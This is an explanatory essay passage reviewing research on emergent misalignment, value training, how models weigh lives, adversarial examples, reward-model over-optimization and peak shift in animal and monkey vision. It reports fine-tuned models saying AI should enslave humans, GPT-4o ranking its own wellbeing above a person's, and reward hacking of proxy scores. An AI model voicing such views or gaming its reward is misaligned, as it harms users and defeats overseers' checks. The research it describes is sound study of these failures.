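Researchers can study what a model learns from training by teaching it something narrow and seeing what else changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

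In one control experiment, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. A model fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The assistant produced the same code in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the code meant for the person who asked for it. The original training seems to have affected something like a concept of betraying a user, and to have changed the model's behaviour wherever that concept was relevant.

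This result gives some support to the disanalogy, even though the behaviour was awful. If a few thousand examples of harming people can train a model to act on a broad concept, examples of helping them might too. Several groups have explained the result as the model taking on a malicious persona it had already learned from text.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. The researchers tested 12 combinations of models and harmful training sets. They gave the models 822 ordinary user prompts and had GPT-5.4 score how evil each answer was. They also measured how closely the original model's internal activity on each prompt resembled its activity on the harmful training examples. After training, the models tended to give more evil answers to the prompts with the closest resemblance, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance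 and evilness. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

That figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer of each network that gave the best result. But the pattern is hard to explain as a wholesale change of character. When the researchers instructed the original models to be evil, the answers were worse on average, but how evil they were didn't consistently depend on distance.

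They also changed the form of training sets while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. When the researchers added random fragments of text to the end of a question, the evilness scores for that question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The responses therefore depended on more than what the question meant.

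The method of training matters too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that misalignment in a family of Qwen models worked through a persona that existed before post-training, but only under some conditions. The model drew on the persona when the researchers trained a small add-on to the network on hidden insecure code, but moved away from it when they trained the whole network on the same data.

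They think that training reduces error in whichever way is easiest. Reusing a persona is easier than learning a special habit for code when the model has little spare capacity, but harder when it has more. If they are right, Carlsmith's argument that early concepts shape motives holds only when using those concepts is the easiest way to do well in training, and a large network may have easier ways.

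Repairing the damage is also less simple than it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a small number of good examples appeared to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers, which had nothing to do with whether the behaviour was good or bad. After the researchers made the answers similar in length without changing their meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

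### Teaching values through documents

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with good values, trying to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more compassionate towards animals. They chose animals partly because companies give them little attention in training, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports. Many of these claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other creatures, but none said that the model should care about animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of example conversations in which an assistant gave compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions about animal welfare, and did so again after further training on ordinary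 conversations.

| Ordinary conversations added | Trained on documents | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents did far better at first, but their advantage had almost disappeared after 5,000 ordinary conversations. The comparison is uneven because the first copy learned from 5.12 million words and word fragments about compassion and the second from only 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both wrote the documents and graded the answers. Documents written by two other models led to lower scores, perhaps partly because the grader scored its own style more highly.

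The documents about animals never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them also scored higher on compassion towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference survived further training. In the comparison of documents with conversations, both copies also scored perfectly on questions that checked whether they extended concern to things that plainly can't feel. In this small test, at least, the training widened the models' care without making it misfire the way human care does with dolls.

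It isn't clear why the effect faded. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents about well-behaved AIs and found that the effect lasted through later training. Tice and colleagues started from models that hadn't yet learned to be assistants, whereas the models in the table above already had, so the order of training may matter. The two studies also differ in other ways.

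*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests timing more directly. It added first-person reflections on values, based on a written constitution, to about 10% of the documents in pretraining. Some models were trained on these reflections from the start, and others only in a later stage between pretraining and post-training. All the models then got identical post-training. The models trained on the reflections from the start followed the constitution better than those that got them late, and only the early group improved on dilemmas about AI risk.

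This tests a slightly different claim from Carlsmith's, although it seems at first to support his. Both groups of models were trained on ordinary human writing from the beginning, so both could form concepts such as honesty early on. They differed in when training connected those concepts to how the model itself should act. If the result holds for larger models, having the concepts early isn't enough, and developers who leave values to the end of training are missing the best time to teach them.

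### How models weigh different people's lives

A model might also learn to care about people but value some much more than others. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such differences by asking models which of two outcomes they preferred, over many pairs, and calculating the utilities that best explained their choices. Larger models made more consistent choices, which the researchers took as evidence that such models have real value systems.

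To compare lives, they varied the number of people saved in each country and fitted the curve

utility = a × ln(number of people) + b

They then worked out how many people in one country had the same utility as one person in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably did not intend any of these preferences.

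But the formula can make a modest preference look enormous. Suppose a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then equals about ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a were only 0.5, meaning that the number of lives had less effect on the model's preferences, the same gap in b would give an exchange rate of about 100 to one. So an extreme rate may arise partly because the model's preferences understate how much better it is to save a hundred people than ten.

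Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that measurements of this kind depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues had made the models choose one outcome or the other. When Khan and colleagues added the option of treating the lives as equal, GPT-4o mostly chose it.

A preference that appears only in forced choices is weak evidence of a settled ranking of human lives, though it could still matter if an AI had to decide which of two hospitals should get the last ventilator. The answers are also only replies to one-line hypotheticals. A better test of whom a model cares about would be to compare how much effort it puts into helping users from Ohio and Osaka with the same medical problem.

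## Extreme inputs in trained networks

Even if training goes well and a model cares about people rather than their approval, it could still care about the wrong things if its concept of a person has extreme inputs, as other learned recognisers do. Most of the evidence on such inputs comes from image classifiers, which only label images, but some comes from reward models.

### How tiny changes add up

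An image classifier computes a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. The simplest kind multiplies each input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight in the score for "ostrich" is either +1 or −1. Brightening each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkening each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01 would make a difference that hardly anyone would notice. But each change adds 0.01 to the score, so together the 10,000 changes raise it by 100.

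If each pixel instead gets brighter or darker by 0.01 at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The score typically moves by about 0.01 × √10,000, which is 1. The deliberate change looks just as faint as the random one but has 100 times the effect. With a million pixels, it would have 1,000 times the effect.

A rise of 100 is also large compared with the differences in score between ordinary images. If the pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their scores would have a standard deviation of 30.

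In a network with many layers, the score is no longer a simple sum, but a computer can still calculate how much making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower it. The list of these rates is called the gradient. To make an adversarial example, researchers change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and often repeat this several times. If a photograph of a bus ends up with a high score for "ostrich", it is an extreme input for that category, since it looks nothing like the ostriches in the training data.

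### The first discoveries, 2013 and 2014

The early experiments used networks that are now obsolete, but they established most of the basic facts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried. In one set, their changes made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label every image an ostrich.

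Szegedy and colleagues also compared these changes with random noise. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them barely readable to people. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, though the share ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

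A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks make these errors because they behave too much like simple sums, which is the explanation behind the worked example above. Others had suspected that the networks were too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single step along the gradient was often enough to cause an error. One digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They compared such networks to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing only from where visitors normally stand. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

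The worked example shows why a recogniser with many inputs can be fragile, but the explanation is incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption and found that networks are unusually irregular in the directions that adversarial changes take.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images from scratch instead of starting from real pictures. They repeatedly mutated the images at random and kept those a network scored highest. Within 50 generations, they had images that looked nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

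AlexNet, which had learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. When the researchers mutated pixels one by one, its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it reached at least 99% on images for 45 categories. A method that favoured regular patterns raised the median to 88.11%.

Many of these patterned images contained a recognisable part of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The part was often repeated many times, and erasing some of the copies tended to lower the network's confidence slightly. No baseball has five sets of stitches, so the extra copies should have counted against the label. Herring gulls make a similar mistake when an excess of one cue makes up for a shortage of another. In this respect the network, though trained on over a million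 photographs, still worked rather like a collection of cues.

The researchers also tried to remove the weakness by retraining the digit classifier with the fooling images as a separate category. Even after many rounds of this, a new search found images that fooled it.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Other researchers used the same kind of search to study networks. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described how to draw the image that most strongly activates a chosen neuron or category. The procedure is called gradient ascent on the input:

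1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the neuron's activity.
3. Adjust the image: new image = old image + step size × gradient.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times.

Training a network also follows a gradient, but it adjusts the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

If nothing else limits the search, the result looks like noise with fine, meaningless patterns, even though the neuron responds to it very strongly. The worked example would lead us to expect this, because the search only has to line pixels up with the weights, and nothing steers it toward arrangements that a camera could record. Olah and colleagues said nobody fully understood why the patterns are so fine. They suspected that one cause is the way many networks shrink an image as they process it, which leaves a checkerboard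 pattern in the gradient.

To get a recognisable picture, researchers add constraints:

- **Less fine detail.** They blur the image at each step or penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes noise but also discourages real edges.
- **Robustness to movement.** They shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive this can build up.
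- **A learned prior.** They search only among images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

Under the strongest constraint, the search picks the best image from an existing collection. The same neuron's extreme input can therefore look like static or a strange painting, or be an ordinary photograph, depending on what the search can vary. Likewise, the "person" that scores highest on an AI's concept of a person would depend on what the AI could choose from.

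These pictures can also mislead. One visualization in the article seemed to show a neuron that responds to the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of visualizations suggested that the neuron mainly responds to the texture of fur, and it also responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations show arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the networks handle real images. A grotesque visualization of "person" would therefore be weak evidence that a network misjudges real images of people.

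### Evidence that people can't see

It is tempting to treat adversarial examples as glitches that better training will eventually remove. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit patterns that really do predict the right label. They called a feature useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of (label × feature) > 0

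where the label is +1 for members of the category and −1 for everything else. A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the worst small change that anyone could make to each image. If a small change can reverse the agreement, the feature is non-robust. A dog's ears are probably a robust feature. A faint pattern across its coat might be a non-robust one, even if it appears in nearly every photograph of a dog.

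Their most striking experiment went as follows:

1. Take a photograph of a dog and pick another category at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph almost imperceptibly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat". To a person, it is a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on a whole set of photographs like this, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

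If the changes had exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network should have learned almost nothing about real cats. It learned a lot. The researchers also ran a harder version, in which the new label always depended on the old one, so that all the dogs might become cats and all the cats trucks. In that version, everything a person could see in the photographs pointed to the wrong answer. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs was:

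| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would get about 10%.

If this is right, a recogniser can do very well on ordinary inputs while relying partly on evidence that no person would think of. For example, a model might distinguish letters by real people from letters by fictional characters partly by punctuation habits that nobody has noticed. It would classify almost every letter correctly and fail only when a person or a search procedure changed a letter's punctuation without changing who wrote it.

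Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes, and later work supports this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that non-robust features are real features, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from features that are truly useful. Some non-robust features may also be less alien than they first seem, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

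The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A second network trained separately might catch an extreme input that exploits a bug in the first, but if the input exploits a pattern in the data, the second network will probably have learned the same pattern.

### Training against small changes

The most successful defence is to train the network on the worst cases. For each training image, developers search for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjust the network to classify the changed image correctly. This stops the network from relying on features that a small change would reverse.

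This training affects more than accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran gradient ascent on networks trained this way, without the usual constraints. The resulting images had easily recognisable features, while ordinary networks mostly produced meaningless patterns. The researchers also tried to change one picture until its internal representation nearly matched that of a completely different picture. In an ordinary network this took hardly any visible change, but in a robustly trained network the first picture had to come to resemble the second.

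Other experiments had similar results. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), raising a category's score in a robustly trained network produced images that resembled the category. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that people, too, can often see adversarial examples for such networks as members of the wrong category.

This is the most encouraging result in this research for anyone who hopes that care could safely attach to a learned concept, because it suggests that training can bring the inputs that a recogniser responds to most strongly closer to what people have in mind. But an image that resembles a dog is still not a dog, just as a reborn doll is not a baby despite the very close resemblance. More realistic extremes could make an AI's mistakes more convincing to people without making them less frequent. Robust training also protects mainly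 against the kinds of change it includes, so a network trained to withstand small changes in brightness may still mistake a doll for a baby.

Networks still make many errors even when the changes to an image are small. In 2024 the best networks classified nearly 100% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the record on adversarially altered images from 71% to 74%, with each pixel changed by at most about 3% of its range. After training networks of many sizes, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% as scale increased, and that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

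In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the altered images. The change had made the original label wrong in about a tenth of cases. For example, a picture labelled "horse" might no longer clearly show a horse. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from wrong labels in the test.

Scale seems to help with milder disturbances, though slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully chosen images were more robust than others trained on far more. The attacks included random noise, masks and changes of artistic style, but none used the attacked model's gradient, so the results are little evidence of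 how these models would handle the worst inputs a determined search could find.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that imperceptible changes to their inputs still severely impair large models that handle both images and text. Defences tend to make these models worse on ordinary images, and the researchers call this trade-off an open problem, though they propose a method that reduces it. Language models also have inputs that produce badly wrong responses. So we can't assume that making a model larger and more capable will make its concepts safe at their extremes.

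### The best and worst answers to one question

Reward models are a closer comparison to care than image classifiers are, because they learn to recognise something like "what people want". Developers also train other models to get high scores from a reward model, which the makers of an image classifier have no reason to do.

Nobody can check every possible image, but it is possible to check every answer that is a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every possible single-token answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others.

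The best answers were mostly sensible. In one model, "LOVE" in capitals came first with 4.56 points, and "felicity" came second with 4.47. In another model by the same developer, "freedom" came first. The one odd word near the top of the first list was "sonder", which a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as your own. Across the ten models, it was also among the few words that scored well as an answer to what the *worst* thing ever is.

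The worst answers were more worrying. In the model that put "freedom" first, a fragment of computer code got the lowest score, and "homosexuals" got the second lowest, below "jihadists" and "raping". Other words for minority groups also scored very badly. None of these words is a good answer to the question, but that doesn't explain why "homosexuals" scored below "raping". Christian and colleagues think that words for these groups appeared unusually often in answers that people had rejected as harmful. If so, the models had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of a bad answer, which makes them cues in the sense used for birds.

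The models also tended to give common words higher scores. After the researchers controlled for how positive the words were, this bias remained in two of the ten models for the "best thing ever" and in eight for the "worst thing ever". They suspect the bias comes from pretraining, where common words are more likely to come next.

The search covered every possible one-token answer, but no longer ones. For the models with the larger vocabulary, there are over 65 billion possible two-token answers. The researchers used gradients to search longer answers instead, and found similar biases. The sensible words at the top of the lists are weak evidence of what the highest-scoring 500-word answer would be.

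The low scores for minority groups show that learned concepts can fail on ordinary inputs, such as the word "homosexuals", as well as on strange ones. A model that learned whom to care about from such a reward model could treat some people worse from its first day of use, even if nobody searched for extreme inputs.

### Pushing harder on a reward model

The harm from a flawed score depends on optimization pressure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an invented example in which a model answers a question well 49% of the time, gives a mediocre answer 49% of the time, and gives a bad one 2% of the time. The true qualities of these answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but it gives the bad answer the highest score because of some irrelevant property.

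Anyone who checked the scores on typical answers would think that the reward model worked well. But suppose that the system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The bad answer wins whenever it appears at least once, so its chance of winning is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

where n is the number of answers. This is 2% for one answer, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. The reward model and the answers haven't changed, but the wider search has turned a rare mistake into the usual result.

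In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in real language models. Asking people to rate huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements. Then they had a language model write many answers, picked the one that a proxy scored highest, and scored that answer with the gold model.

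The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For this best-of-n method, the results fitted the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers. α reflects how much good the proxy does at first, and β how quickly its flaws take over. The peak comes at d = α/2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

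| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain declines slowly after the peak. If the formula held that far, the gain would disappear only when the system chose from about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Choosing among a model's own answers is a weak kind of search because most of them are fairly normal.

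Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, since each step builds on the last. Its results followed a slightly different formula but showed the same rise and fall. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked about as well as stopping early. Larger proxies and more training data led to better results and less over-optimization. Increasing the size of the model being trained from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the proxy more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

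They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, much as herring gulls prefer bigger eggs.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same rise and fall across model sizes and methods, including methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

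Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the most that anyone can gain from a proxy grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the system may move from its usual answers (the square of Gao and colleagues' d). If K is large, only M matters, and it matters very little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. Doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons.

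The formula closely fitted the noise-free experiments, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. As in the earlier study, another model stood in for people, so the results leave out people's mistakes about what is good for them. Still, they suggest that the amount of search a proxy can safely support grows with the logarithm of the amount of data used to train it. A system whose power to search grows quickly will therefore soon search more than its makers can train the proxy to support safely.

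Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could manipulate a reward model on purpose. Their own models were too weak to do this, but the warning has become more relevant since 2022.

Researchers had to search for nearly all of the extreme inputs described here. In the three-answer example, a system that only compares two drafts ends up with the bad one about 4% of the time. So a model's concept of a person very probably has high-scoring inputs that aren't people, but this doesn't show that an AI that cares about people will ever encounter them or search for them.

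## Extreme inputs in animal and human recognition

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple training can make an animal respond more strongly to something new than to the thing it learned about. This is evidence against the disanalogy, because if human care misfired due to inborn cues, the responses that animals and people learn should have no extreme inputs.

### Pigeons and an untrained colour

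In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson published an experiment in which he gave groups of pigeons food for pecking at a disc lit with yellowish-green light, at a wavelength of 550 nanometres. One group saw only this colour in training. When Hanson tested these birds on a range of wavelengths, they pecked most at 550 nm and less the further the wavelength was from it.

Four other groups also saw a second colour that never brought food. For one group this was 560 nm, slightly yellower than the rewarded one. These birds later pecked most at 540 nm, a greener colour they had not seen in training, and much less at 530 nm (Livesey and McLaren, 2009). Psychologists call this peak shift. In *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*, Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues (2024) note that the shift was larger when the unrewarded colour was closer to the rewarded one.

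The standard explanation comes from the psychologists Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull. Reward creates a tendency to peck, which is strongest at the rewarded colour and fades on both sides. Lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back, which is strongest at the unrewarded colour and also fades. The response is the difference between the two. If x is the distance from the rewarded colour, and the unrewarded colour is at x = 1, a simple version is

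response = e^(−x²/2) − 0.5 × e^(−(x − 1)²/2)

| Colour (x) | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| −0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The peak is at about x = −0.29. Compared with the rewarded colour, the colour at the peak lowers the pigeon's tendency to peck by 0.04 but lowers its tendency to hold back by 0.08. If the unrewarded colour were at x = 2, the peak would be at only about −0.11, which fits Hanson's finding that more distant unrewarded colours caused smaller shifts.

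The formula doesn't fit all the data, since it implies that birds trained on two colours should peck less at their peak (0.74) than birds trained on one (1.00), and Hanson's two-colour birds pecked more. Still, the explanation doesn't require an inborn preference for greener light. If the unrewarded colour had been on the other side of the rewarded colour, the peak would have moved the other way.

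### Responses that keep rising

The shift in Hanson's pigeons was small, and their response fell again soon after the peak. Other learned responses keep getting stronger as the stimulus gets more extreme. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, describe an experiment in which one group of rats was rewarded for responding to noise at 87 decibels but not at 78, and another group was trained the opposite way. The first group responded more as the noise got louder, and the second responded more as it got quieter. Bell-shaped curves like those in the table can't produce a response that keeps rising.

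Ghirlanda and Enquist's own explanation starts from the cells in the eye or ear. Each stimulus produces a pattern of activity in these cells, and an animal responds according to how much a new pattern overlaps with the rewarded pattern, minus how much it overlaps with the unrewarded one:

score = (a₁ − b₁)s₁ + (a₂ − b₂)s₂ + … + (aₙ − bₙ)sₙ

Here a is the rewarded pattern, b the unrewarded one and s the new one. They suggested testing this with two lamps. Suppose an animal gets a reward when the left lamp has a brightness of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, but not when the two are swapped. The score is then

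0.2 × left − 0.2 × right

The rewarded combination scores 0.04. Turning the left lamp up to 1 and the right one off leaves the total brightness unchanged but raises the score to 0.2. The animal should therefore prefer this arrangement, which is more extreme than any it had learned about. The model predicts only the order of an animal's preferences, so the fivefold difference in score doesn't mean that the animal would respond five times as often.

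Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this kind of sum. Here, the weights are the difference between the two training patterns. If Ghirlanda and Enquist are right, animals make exaggerated responses for a closely related reason, whether the weights come from evolution or from a week of laboratory training.

Their model also covers supernormal eggs, if the bird's own egg counts as the rewarded pattern and the ground around the nest as the unrewarded one. The same article describes a learned case that is closer to how people recognise each other. Zebra finches learn early in life to tell males from females by looking at their parents. Males later prefer a beak colour that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does. No gene needs to specify that colour, because a young male can acquire the preference by learning to tell his parents apart.

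In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed this kind of evidence in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They concluded that the patterns are largely the same for learned and inherited responses, and that peak shift and supernormality do not differ in principle. How the stimulus changes makes a large difference. When a change only redistributes the same amount of stimulation, as a change of colour roughly does, the strongest response is to a stimulus close to the familiar one, and it is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. When a change adds or removes stimulation, the response often keeps rising and can become considerably stronger.

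So the disanalogy's explanation of misfires depends little on the cues being inborn. It may still depend a lot on their being crude, because these experiments mostly varied a single property, such as loudness. A pigeon in Hanson's experiment, for example, had no evidence about the disc except its colour.

### Images that make neurons fire

Recognising a face or a body takes many properties at once, and researchers have looked for extreme inputs to the parts of the brain that do this. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing with many neurons that respond to faces, bodies or places. They used a network that had learned from over a million photographs to turn any list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search had four steps:

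1. Start with 40 random grey textures.
2. Show each one to the monkey for a tenth of a second and record how fast the chosen neuron fires.
3. Keep the ten best pictures, and make 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the lists of numbers behind the whole set.
4. Repeat for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

The researchers ran this search 46 times in six monkeys. The neurons' response to the evolving pictures changed significantly in 45 of the searches, and almost always grew. In 25 searches, the neuron's strongest response to an evolved picture differed significantly from its strongest response to a natural one, and the evolved picture drew the stronger response in 24 of those.

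The resulting pictures had some structure but did not clearly depict anything. Out of 2,550 natural images, one neuron responded best to the faces and torsos of monkeys. The search using that neuron produced a brown shape on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with several dark spots. Searches on other days led to similar pictures. The search using another neuron produced something like a black dot on tan, perhaps a single eye. The researchers suggest that such neurons measure properties that distinguish one thing from another, and that the evolved pictures have more extreme values of these properties than anything a monkey would normally see.

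Some of these responses depend on learning. The pictures generated for one brain site resembled a staff member in the required mask and gown. Photographs of a familiar animal carer drew a response about 4% stronger, making this one of the few cases in which a natural image did better than a generated one. Monkeys have no inborn template for a surgical mask, so the researchers concluded that experience plays a major role in what these neurons respond to.

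A second team published results from a different method on the same day. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo matched neurons in monkeys' area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, with units in an artificial network, then used the network to design images to activate particular neurons. These images made the neurons about 40% more active on average than natural images did, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. They didn't resemble natural objects either. The network predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy but responses to the artificial ones with only 54%, so even a good model of a recogniser can poorly predict its responses to extreme inputs.

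However, a single neuron doesn't determine what a monkey sees. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Monkeys presumably don't confuse these things, so their brains must use other neurons to tell them apart. An image that makes one neuron fire at a record rate may therefore look like a brown blob to the monkey.

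Ponce and colleagues also tried to drive many neurons at once, using the average response of up to 32 sites in each of three monkeys. The response grew at 61% of the sites in one monkey, 93% in another and 99.5% in the third. So the search still worked on several recognisers together. But the sites were less than half a millimetre apart, and neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things. A better test would drive neurons that rely on separate kinds of evidence, such as a face's shape and the sound of its voice.

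### Altered images shown to people

It is harder to test whether an altered image changes what a person sees, because someone who looks at a slightly altered picture of an elephant will still call it an elephant. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, got around this by limiting how long people could look. They made changes that fooled many different networks, adjusted the process to match the early stages of human vision, and found that the changes also influenced people's answers.

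The result left open whether the changes had pushed people towards the networks' category or had only made the pictures harder to read. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this in two ways. In the first, 38 people saw a picture briefly and chose between its real category and the false one, such as dog or cat. Each pixel had changed by at most 32 levels on a scale of 255. For comparison, other pictures had the same pattern of changes turned upside down, which hardly affects networks. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright pattern.

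In the other experiments, people could look for as long as they liked. They saw two nearly identical versions of one picture and had to choose, for example, the more cat-like, even if the picture showed something else entirely. The changes were also smaller, between 2 and 16 levels. Almost 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

| Comparison | How much more often than chance people agreed with the networks |
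|---|---|
| Picture of a cat made more cat-like, or less | 3 to 5 points |
| Picture of something else made more cat-like, or altered with the same pattern in mirror image | 5 to 7 points |
| Picture of something else pushed towards one false category, or towards another | 5 to 7 points |

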